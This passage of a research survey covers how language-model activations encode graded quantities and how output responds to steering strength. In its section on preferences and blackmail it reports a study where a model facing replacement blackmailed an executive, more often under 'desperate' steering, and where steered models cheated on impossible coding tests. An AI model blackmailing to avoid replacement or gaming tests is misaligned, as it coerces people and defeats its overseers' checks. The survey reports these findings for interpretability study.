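One reason may be that the directions aren't specific to their properties. When Heinzerling and Inui edited along one property's direction and asked about another property, the answer often changed too. For example, editing along the birth-year direction shifted answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

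Some of these side effects are reasonable, because someone born later usually dies later. But they could also come from a shared direction for small and large numbers, which the model turns into a year, a height or a population depending on the question. Heinzerling and Inui propose this for the smaller model, and a mixture of shared and specific directions for the larger one. A high projection onto the "birth year" direction might then mean only that the model will output a large number.

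El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models also use these directions to compare people. They asked questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi and pushed the second name's activation along the first PLS component. On birth-year questions, this changed the answer more often than random pushes did in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect disappeared after about the first half of the layers. On latitude questions, which they tested only in Llama 3, the effect was much closer to that of random pushes, but the model was near chance on those questions anyway. They counted any changed answer as a success and didn't explore the size of the push, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger push shifts a person's birth year by more years.

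### A scale or a set of clusters

Gurnee and Tegmark's concern about country features also applies to dates. A probe might detect which era or region a name belongs to and learn the order of the eras only from its training labels.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a predictor that was given the true country of each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's data and always answered with that country's average coordinates. Its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 probes. A predictor given only the century of a person's death had an $R^2$ of almost 1. High scores on these datasets therefore don't require any information about position within a country or a century.

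Barenholtz reproduced the probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.35 for latitude within countries and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. Replacing each prediction of year of death with the average prediction for its true century raised the $R^2$ from 0.78 to 0.94, so most of the differences between predictions for people who died in the same century were errors.

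Word associations can produce this kind of grouping. Barenholtz trained the same probes on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and western places had vectors closer to the names of American universities. Probes on these word vectors had an $R^2$ of about 0.5 to 0.6 on coordinates. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which identify the person or place unambiguously, reached 0.79 on coordinates and 0.80 on year of death. On the same names, probes on Llama-2 reached about 0.9 on coordinates and 0.82 on year of death.

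If the probe relies on the clusters, an intermediate projection can reflect the model's uncertainty instead of an intermediate value. Suppose a model can't tell whether "London" means the British capital, at 51.5° north, or the city in Ontario, at 43.0°. If both are equally likely, a regression that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average, which is a latitude of 47.2° and a longitude in the middle of the Atlantic. A name the model doesn't recognize would similarly get a prediction close to the average of the training data.

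There is also evidence that activations encode latitude within countries. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. This raised the correlation with latitude within countries to 0.55. Training the original probe gave little weight to this information, because differences between countries make up 96% of the variation in latitude. The new probe used the same weights for every country, so the activations seem to share a rough north-south direction across countries. The same method barely changed the correlation for death dates within a century, from 0.12 to 0.13.

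A probe trained without anyone who died between 1600 and 1814 had a median error of 97 years on those people, about the same as with ordinary training. When the people left out had died between 1815 and 2021, the error was 337 years. So the probe could fill a gap between periods in its training data but couldn't extend the scale beyond them. Overlapping clusters would also explain this, because someone from 1700 shares vocabulary with people from 1600 and 1800. When Barenholtz left out a continent at a time, the probes did worse than always predicting the average location. He tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

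Longitude complicates the test because 179° east and 179° west are close together on the globe but at opposite ends of a straight scale. Chen and colleagues got a more recognizable map when they trained probes to minimize distance on the globe. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 in one of its longitude tests and suggests on that basis that the model may represent longitude as a loop. If it does, a failure to extrapolate along a line is weaker evidence for clusters.

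Barenholtz proposes testing probes on names whose stated location or date conflicts with what the surrounding words suggest. The probe's output would match the surrounding words if it reads clusters, and the stated location or date if it reads a value.

Interventions could also distinguish the readings if researchers checked the model's answers at intermediate edits. The midpoint between the coordinates of Tokyo and Buenos Aires is in eastern Kenya. If the model reads location from a scale, moving Tokyo's activation halfway to Buenos Aires's should raise Kenya's score above those of Japan and Argentina. If it reads membership in regions, Japan's score should fall and Argentina's rise, with no reason for Kenya to come first. The same test works for years. Halfway between 1902 and 1957, a scale should make years around 1930 most likely, whereas clusters should split the probability between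 years near 1902 and years near 1957.

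## Graded and ordinal concepts

A birth year or a latitude has a true value in fixed units, so researchers can measure how far off a projection is. "Warm", "hot" and "boiling" form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the size of the steps between them. Hot is more than warm, but the step from warm to hot can't be compared with the step from hot to boiling. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences are equal changes in temperature. Going from 40°C to 50°C is the same change as going from 70°C to 80°C.

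If $s$ is the position on a scale, the two kinds of scale predict different things for a projection $\pi$:

$$\text{ordinal: } \pi = g(s) \text{ for some increasing function } g, \qquad \text{interval: } \pi = a\,s + b \text{ with } a > 0.$$

Suppose four soups have these projections onto two directions for heat:

| Soup | Temperature | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 40°C | 1 | 1 |
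| Warm | 50°C | 2 | 5 |
| Hot | 70°C | 4 | 6 |
| Boiling | 100°C | 7 | 7 |

Both directions put the soups in the right order, so both have a rank correlation of 1 with temperature. Direction A also has the right spacing, since its projection rises by 1 for every 10 degrees. Most of the change in direction B's projection occurs between lukewarm and warm, and a straight line explains only 70% of the variation in its projections.

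The spacing matters for averages. Lukewarm and boiling soup have an average temperature of 70°C, while warm and hot soup average 60°C. On direction A, the first pair averages 4 and the second 3. On direction B, the first pair averages 4 and the second 5.5, which wrongly ranks the cooler pair higher.

The difference between interval and ordinal scales also matters for steering. On an interval scale, the same push along the direction should add the same amount of heat to any soup. On an ordinal scale, the push only has to avoid making the soup cooler. Heinzerling and Inui's definition of a monotonic representation requires only the equivalent for birth years, that a push toward later years doesn't make the year earlier.

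To test spacing, researchers need an outside measure, such as thermometer readings for soup or human ratings for emotions. Ratings are a weaker standard because people may not treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

### From small to big

The idea of reading degrees from a direction is older than today's language models. In *Semantic projection* (2018), Grand and colleagues used word embeddings, which are static word vectors, and drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "big" and projected the names of animals onto it:

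$$\text{size}(\text{elephant}) = v_{\text{elephant}}\cdot\frac{v_{\text{big}}-v_{\text{small}}}{\lVert v_{\text{big}}-v_{\text{small}}\rVert}.$$

Projecting animal names onto a line from "dumb" to "smart" ordered them by intelligence, and projecting them onto a line from "safe" to "dangerous" ordered them by danger. Such projections predicted human judgments of many properties across many kinds of everyday objects. The method specifies only the two ends of each scale, so the order of everything in between comes from the statistics of text.

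Those statistics might reflect how often people mention an animal's size more than the size itself. If writers call elephants big more often than they call whales big, an elephant could have a larger projection than a whale. The projection would then measure the strength of the evidence that an animal is big, which usually increases with its size.

Researchers still build directions from two opposite poles. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, such as honesty and deception, by subtracting the mean activation over stories about one pole from the mean over stories about the other. With 8 stories per pole, a direction separated new stories fairly well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.93), but two directions built from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which puts them more than 60° apart. Two such directions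 could both separate the clear cases at the ends but rank the cases in the middle differently. With 1,000 stories per pole, the cosine rose above 0.99.

### Left and right in Congress

DW-NOMINATE scores measure American lawmakers' political positions from their votes, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models with 7 billion parameters to write a statement by each of 552 lawmakers. They trained ridge regressions to predict each lawmaker's score from the output of single attention heads.

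On lawmakers left out of training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the true scores. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was around 0.15.

Much of this could come from recognizing a lawmaker's party. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Democrat has a lower score than every Republican. A probe that gave one value to all Democrats and a higher one to all Republicans would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with those scores, even though it couldn't tell moderates from radicals within a party.

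Kim and colleagues also replaced each score with its cube, which keeps the order but squeezes the moderates together and spreads out the extremes. New probes trained on the cubes still reached a rank correlation of about 0.84, but their $R^2$ was about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the original scores. Linear probes therefore fit the original spacing better than the distorted one, as we would expect if the model represented the scores on an interval scale.

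But a probe that recognized only the party would show a similar drop. If scores within each party followed a bell curve with a spread of 0.15, centered on −0.4 for Democrats and 0.4 for Republicans, knowing the party would explain 88% of the variation in scores but only 50% of the variation in their cubes. Cubing makes differences within a party a larger share of the total variation. Establishing the spacing would require testing the probes within each party.

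The probes also ranked news outlets, which have no party affiliation, by political slant. When the models wrote as each of 400 outlets, the probes' rankings had a correlation of 0.80 in Llama 2, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.72 in Vicuna, with no further training. This makes it unlikely that the probes had merely picked up memorized scores for individual lawmakers, though a model may still associate an outlet such as Fox News with Republicans. Adding the probes' directions to the heads' outputs also moved the models' essays to the right or left, depending on the sign of the added vector.

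### A rising dose of Tylenol

Emotions have no equivalent of a voting record from which to measure their degree. Sofroniew and colleagues built 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories labelled with an emotion but not its degree, so a story about an uneasy character and one about a panicking character could both count as "afraid". They used 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, and took activations only from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral conversations.

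Sofroniew and colleagues then changed a single number in a prompt to test whether the vectors respond to degree. The user writes, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain," and the dose X varies from safe to life-threatening. They measured projections at the last token before the model's reply. As the dose rose, the projection onto "afraid" rose and the projection onto "calm" fell.

The words were the same at every dose, so the vector can't simply be responding to frightening vocabulary. A second version of the prompt suggests that it doesn't just respond to large digits either. In this version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The two prompts showed no clear difference on the "terrified" vector in early layers. The difference appeared in later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context, and was pronounced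 just before the reply.

It is harder to tell which quantity the projection follows, because a larger dose makes the injury worse and more likely, and also makes it more obvious that the message calls for alarm. The projection could measure how much fear the situation warrants (intensity) or how probable it is that fear is the relevant emotion at all (confidence).

Danger could raise the projection on either reading, because a higher probability of harm can make fear more intense. The user expresses no fear in the second prompt, which suggests that the vector reflects an assessment of the situation. It may also reflect the coming reply. Across another set of prompts, projections at the token just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. A high "afraid" projection at 8,000 mg could therefore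 partly mean that the model is very likely to answer with alarm.

The fall in "calm" may not be independent evidence, since it could be the same change as the rise in an opposite emotion. The researchers subtracted the average emotion vector from every vector, and vectors for opposite emotions tend to have negative cosine similarity.

To test whether the magnitude along a fear direction encodes confidence or intensity, one could compare a prompt where fear is certain but mild ("I'm definitely a little nervous about the dentist") with one where it is uncertain but would be extreme (a noise downstairs that is either a cat or an intruder).

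The dose test also doesn't establish an interval scale, because danger doesn't rise by the same amount with each milligram. An extra 1,000 mg adds little danger after a first tablet but a great deal near a toxic dose. The experiment supports the claim that the projections are in the right order, but their spacing can't be checked because there is no agreed measure of fear.

### Preferences and blackmail

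For preferences, the researchers built an interval scale themselves. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, a 200-point gap always means that the higher-rated option wins about 76% of the time. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

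An activity's projection onto the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with its Elo score, and its projection onto the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. The researchers then added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens of half the activities, at a strength of 0.5, and repeated the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Against an option that had the same score before steering, an activity would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

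Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector correlated at 0.85 with that emotion's original correlation with preference. But the experiment used only one strength per vector, so it can compare emotions with each other but can't show whether doubling the strength of the bliss vector would double its effect.

Other experiments in the study did vary the steering strength, and some effects rose and then fell. In one scenario, an early version of the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector reduced it to zero. With the "angry" vector, the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined.

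The transcripts show why the rate declined. At a strength of 0.1, the model was so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Blackmail takes some anger and some planning, so its rate can fall while the anger in the text keeps growing. A curve that rises and then falls is therefore weak evidence that a direction has stopped measuring intensity, unless the measured behavior itself comes in degrees.

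On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, subtracting the "calm" direction made the model cheat more and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The researchers observed that these outbursts generally increased with steering strength, as expected if magnitude encodes intensity. Adding the "desperate" direction also made the model cheat more, in some cases with no visible emotion.

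A steady rise can also mislead if the average leaves out failed answers. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) found that larger doses of a gratitude vector steadily increased a measure of the intended emotion. At the highest dose, only 72% of the answers were still in a usable format, and the average excludes the rest.

Smaller models seem to rely less on such directions. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) projected tweets onto eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A classifier using only the eight projections distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing the emotion directions from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions,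 with changes of matched size. On movie reviews, the extra loss was even smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Apparently, the models can get most of the sentiment information in these projections from elsewhere, or use little of it in their answers.

### Arousal is not the same as intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how agitated they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found that, across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main direction of variation among their emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the next had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal.

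The arousal result is less robust than the valence result. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, using 205,200 newly generated stories. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. But the arousal correlation held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

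Arousal is also hard to read from single words. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted a valence direction and an arousal direction to emotion vectors from three models, then projected 44,728 words onto them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The researchers attribute the weaker arousal result to arousal's dependence on the situation, which a word alone doesn't supply.

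Steering worked better. Adding the arousal direction raised the arousal of the generated text by up to 0.50 on a five-point scale and hardly changed its valence. Subtracting it at the same strength lowered arousal by only 0.16, so equal steps along the direction didn't produce equal changes in the output. Steering along the valence direction raised arousal in both directions, by 0.49 towards pleasant and 0.22 towards unpleasant. Sun and colleagues note that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

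Researchers sometimes call the arousal axis "intensity", but the two differ. Deep grief, for example, is intense but low in arousal. The axis can rank rage above grief, but it is a poor guide to which of two grieving people is grieving more. In Sun and colleagues' data, the emotions lie roughly on a circle, with joy opposite sadness and excitement opposite calmer states. If this circular layout also encoded the strength of an emotion, strength would most naturally be the distance from the center and the angle would give the kind of emotion, as in the code that uses length for presence and angle for value. But each point on the circle is an average over all texts with one label, so the experiment doesn't show where mild and strong versions of the same emotion lie.

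### The bend between joy and anger

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotion representations form a V rather than a circle. They had Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the models' activations and used its accuracy as the distance between them. When they laid the emotions out in a plane to match these distances, neutral was near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other.

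If valence is the first coordinate and arousal the second, neutral can be placed at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1). The midpoint of the straight path from joy to anger is then (0, 1), which has the valence of neutral and the arousal of joy and anger. Few texts have this combination, except perhaps expressions of surprise. Choi and Weber suggest that steering along this path may therefore push activations into a sparsely populated region that later layers handle badly.

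The V might partly come from how they measured distance. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two emotions at opposite ends of a scale can't be much further apart than either is from the middle. For example, if unpleasant, neutral and pleasant texts lie on a straight line and classifiers separate each neighboring pair with 90% accuracy, the two ends should be 1.8 apart, but they can't be more than 1 apart. With the ends 1 apart, drawing the distances to scale bends the line into a V with an angle of about 67°. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with a distance based on the cosine between average activations and reported the same main findings, which makes this explanation less likely.

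They describe the curvature as modest. In the middle 80% of cases, the distance along a chain of neighboring emotions was 1.0 to 1.8 times the direct distance for Gemma and 0.8 to 1.4 times for Mistral. No path can be shorter than a straight line, so the values below 1 show that these estimates are rough.

Their test of steering along the curve was inconclusive. In Llama 3 70B, steering from joy to anger by way of neutral produced text that three human raters found just as incoherent as the text from steering directly. The method may not have followed the curve, because adding two vectors at the same layer is equivalent to adding their sum, which is still a straight push.

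A projection can still give the right order despite a bend like this. On the V, the valence coordinate increases from anger through neutral to joy, and *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also reports a continuous progression from anger and disgust through a neutral region to joy and trust. The bend does change distance, because the straight line from anger to joy is shorter than the path through neutral.

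A curve that folds back on itself can also destroy the order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examined a network that encodes positions along a range. Distances along the curve of activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding curve of outputs. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was 0.06, because positions far apart in the range could lie close together in activation space.

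Choi and Weber also found that distance from the boundary between two emotions tracks confidence. Comments the model misclassified lay closer to the boundary between its answer and the correct one. A second classifier used these distances from all layers to predict whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Gemma and 0.87 in Mistral, and an expected calibration error of about 0.01. The comments had no labels for how joyful or angry they were, so it is unclear whether the distances also rise with intensity.

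### Warm but not hot

A listener who hears that some pets like the sun usually infers that not all of them do. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, and its strength varies by word. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied 121 such pairs of weak and strong words in four language models. The graded quantity is how strongly each weak word rules out the stronger one, so the study doesn't test whether a model places "warm" between "cool" and "hot".

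Cho extracted activations for three versions of each sentence: the original with "some", one with "all" and one with "not all". Cho used a single steering direction $v$, pointing from the "all" version to the "not all" version, for every pair of words. Cho then added a multiple of $v$ to the original sentence's activation and checked whether the result had higher cosine similarity with the "all" version or the "not all" version.

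Steering every pair with the same strength made "not all" readings much more common in all four models, but it did not preserve the pairs' ranking by how strongly they leaned towards that reading. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. Cho then sorted the pairs into five grades and gave each grade its own strength, which raised the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models' activations encode graded sensitivity to these inferences.

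The evidence for this is limited. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ moves any activation towards the "not all" side, which largely explains the increase in "not all" readings. Cho changed stored activations without running the rest of the model on them, so the result doesn't show what the models would have written. The grades also introduced differences between the pairs from outside the experiment.

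The loss of order under uniform steering is more informative. Adding the same vector to every activation can't change the order of their projections onto that vector, so the loss must have another cause. Each pair has its own "all" and "not all" versions, and the shared direction may fit some pairs better than others. Counting could also hide the order, because even perfectly ordered projections can look unordered when an experiment records only which side of a threshold each case falls on. "Not all" readings were rare before steering, and if they became nearly universal for many pairs afterwards, there would be little order left to measure.

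### Ten words, five numbers

Thresholds and defaults also come between a graded concept and a model's behavior. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" more time on innovation, among ten such words, and had the model set the share of their time. Each word had 30 runs. With the sampling temperature at zero, the ten words produced only five different median answers:

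| Word | Median share of time |
|---|---|
| Moderately | 45% |
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| The three words from considerably to significantly | between 50% and 70% |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The rank correlation between the words' expected strength and the answers was high, at 0.845, but four words shared one answer, and "moderately" came out below "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may take "moderately" as advice to show restraint. The expected order was his own, and he hadn't yet checked it against human judgments.

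The same word also meant different amounts in different situations. When the prompt stated that innovation currently took up 0% or 5% of the time, weak and strong words led to answers about 40 percentage points apart. At a starting share of 50%, the difference was 5 points. At 75%, the median answer was 80% for each of the ten words. At 89%, the model often made no change, mostly for the stronger words.

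Tabach measured only the answers, so the collapse from ten words to five numbers doesn't show that the model's activations distinguish only five degrees. A model could represent "slightly" and "mildly" at different points along a direction and still answer 50% for both, much as Llama 2 gave the same birth year for Karl Popper over a range of edits. Projecting the activations for the ten words onto a direction for degree would show whether the distinctions are already missing from the activations or are lost only when the model outputs a number.

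## How output changes with steering strength

Tabach varied one word in a prompt and recorded how much the answer changed. Steering lets researchers vary the projection itself. They add a direction to a model's activations at several strengths and plot the output against the strength, which gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. Many of these curves rise smoothly, but a smooth rise does not by itself show that the model treats the projection as an amount.

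### Making the curve

Braun measured how output changes with steering strength in Llama 2 7B for 36 behaviors, using a separate set of two-option questions for each. For example, one question tests for a preference for smaller, immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For 250 questions per behavior, Braun filled in each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations.

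Braun then added multiples of this vector, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, while the model read 500 new questions. Braun measured the effect by the logit difference, the model's score for the answer that fits the behavior minus its score for the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the seven logit differences, one for each multiple, averaged over the questions. If the average rises by 2 whenever the multiple increases by 1, the steerability is 2. Other researchers plot readers' ratings or how often a behavior occurs, such as the blackmail rate in the experiments on Claude.

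Steering strength also needs a unit. In Braun's experiment, a multiple of 1 moves the projection by the distance between the two groups' averages, so a multiple of 1.5 moves an average "wait a week" activation past the average "take it now" activation. Sofroniew and colleagues expressed strength as a fraction of the typical norm at the layer. Raw lengths are hard to compare across models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) needed doses of up to 4,096 for Gemma 3 12B, while the highest dose for the other models was between 13 and 77.

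The same nominal dose can also be weak for one concept and strong for another. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, the lowest dose of a gratitude vector had a smaller effect than a text meant to evoke gratitude, while the lowest dose of a vector for lack of control had a larger effect than the corresponding text.

A slope summarizes a curve well only where the curve is roughly straight. Pinto instead fitted S-shaped curves and recorded the midpoint, the dose that produces half of the full effect. The experiment applied the same steering vectors to models in ordinary chat and working as agents with tools. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent setting was 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the dose. In one experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio went from 10 to 0.84 across doses. A comparison at a single dose could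 therefore have made either setting look easier to steer.

The fitted maximum effects were almost identical in the chat and agent settings, but the midpoints mostly differed. Gemma reached half of the full effect as an agent at 62% of the steering strength required in chat.

### Why the curve flattens

One cause is normalization, after which a layer reads the projection divided by the norm. Suppose an activation has a projection of 1 onto a direction and the rest of it, at right angles to the direction, has length 10. After adding $a$ along the direction, the normalized reading is

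$$\frac{1+a}{\sqrt{(1+a)^2+10^2}}.$$

| Added | Projection | Reading of the direction | Reading gained per unit added | Reading of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.087 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The fourth column gives the average gain since the previous row. The last units added have about a thirtieth of the effect of the first ones. The curve flattens once the projection is comparable to the length of the rest of the activation, so it flattens at different steering strengths for different tokens. If the rest had length 20 instead of 10, reaching a reading of 0.71 would take 19 units instead of 9.

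The last column may explain why strong steering damages the text. The rest of the activation encodes the topic, the grammar and other information about the passage. After an addition of 49, later layers receive all of this at a fifth of its original size.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as steering strength grows without limit, the model's next-token probabilities approach the same values for every prompt. Later layers normalize their inputs, so their outputs stay bounded while the added vector keeps growing. The final activation therefore ends up pointing along the steering vector.

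A second cause is the conversion of scores into probabilities. Suppose steering adds 2 to the logit difference between two answers for each unit of strength, starting from −4. As the logit difference rises steadily from −4 to 4, the probability of the first answer goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A plot of how often the behavior occurs would level off even though each unit of strength still adds 2 to the logit difference. If a prompt starts near 98%, steering can raise the probability by only about 2 percentage points.

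The third cause is that strong steering produces activations unlike any the model processed in training, and later layers may handle them badly, so the curve can fall instead of leveling off. In one of Pinto's agent experiments, on OLMo 2 7B, the effect reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at a dose of 43, by which point the text was no longer coherent. The fitted midpoint was on this downward stretch, about 20 units above the midpoint in chat, but the effect first crossed one half 3.6 units below the chat midpoint. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

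### From "glad" to "ecstatic"

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out the shape of the curve in a simplified language model without normalization layers. Each concept in it is a group of words, and the model has learned the probability of each next word exactly. The steering vector is a difference of means between contexts with the concept and contexts without it. Adding $\alpha$ times this vector changes the score of every word $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, where

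$$M(z) = \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ in contexts with the concept} - \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ in contexts without it}.$$

Suppose a model is about to describe someone's mood and can choose between "fine", "glad" and "ecstatic", which have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Let $M$ for joy be 0, 1 and 2 for these words, so "glad" is typically 2.7 times as likely in joyful contexts as in others, and "ecstatic" is 7.4 times as likely.

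| Strength | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "glad" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 98.4% |

As steering strength increases, the total probability of joyful words follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of "glad" alone rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model the probabilities of most words rise and then fall, and only words with the highest $M$ keep gaining.

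They also found both patterns in real models. Across eleven language models and twelve concepts, the probability of most individual words rose and then fell as steering strength increased, and the share of answers that a judge model labelled as showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when a punctuation mark became the most likely next token. At very high strength, the most likely next words when steering toward joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

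Steering along a direction that encodes only confidence can still make the text more intense. In this model, the mood of the steered text goes from fine to glad to ecstatic, although nothing in the model represents how joyful a person is. $M$ measures how strongly a word's presence is evidence of a joyful context. Steering favors "ecstatic" because it is the more distinctive word, and it would also favor a mild word that appeared almost only in joyful contexts. Intense words are probably often distinctive ones, so a reader of the steered text might conclude that the direction measures intensity.

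The same analysis predicts how much steering at low strength degrades the model's output. If a model has learned the exact probabilities, its loss is already at a minimum, so a small push in either direction raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the strength. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts the increase in loss to a quarter, while the gain in the concept's probability falls only by roughly half. On a million tokens of web text, steering real models in either direction raised their loss, which leveled off at high strengths, as predicted.

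### What readers saw

Most evidence on steered emotions comes from automatic classifiers. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked people instead. They built vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 participants rated texts written in response to 19 prompts, scoring how intense each emotion was from 0 to 7. These are the average ratings for the emotion that the researchers steered towards:

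| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

The rating for joy peaked at 4.63, at a steering strength of 0.30, while the rating for surprise never responded to steering. For most of the emotions, comprehensibility began to fall at strengths of about 0.15 to 0.2, well before the ratings for fear and disgust stopped rising. Steering towards anger also raised the ratings for disgust and sadness.

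The participants rated intensity, but the experiment can't separate intensity from confidence, because the texts became more intense and also more clearly expressed the emotion as the strength rose. Diallo and colleagues also ran a classifier that gives the probability that a text expresses each emotion. Across the eight strengths, that probability correlated with the human ratings at 0.985 for disgust and 0.973 for fear.

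The average rating can rise gradually with steering strength even if every text is either clearly fearful, with a rating of 5, or not fearful at all, with a rating of 0. This can happen when prompts switch at different strengths. If one prompt in ten has switched at the lowest strength and nine in ten at the highest, the average climbs from 0.5 to 4.5. Diallo and colleagues report large differences between individual ratings, which they attribute partly to the participants and partly to the prompts. A histogram of the ratings at each strength would show whether moderately fearful texts account for the middle of the curve.

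Experiments with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features suggest that this is a real possibility. These experiments often use clamping, which sets a feature's strength to a fixed value on every token instead of adding a constant. If a feature has a strength of 3 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping it to 10 adds 7 to the first and 10 to the second. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the method to SAE research from 2023, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) extended to Claude 3 Sonnet. The clamped value is in the feature's own units, so researchers can compare it with the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

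*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool that finds SAE features for a described behavior and computes a target value for each. The researchers used it to steer two Llama models toward 14 behaviors, such as humor, empathy and conciseness, while the models answered 171 exam questions. For comparison, they asked for the behavior in the prompt. A judge model scored behavior and coherence on a scale up to 5.

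| | Llama 8B, prompt | Llama 8B, steering | Llama 70B, prompt | Llama 70B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

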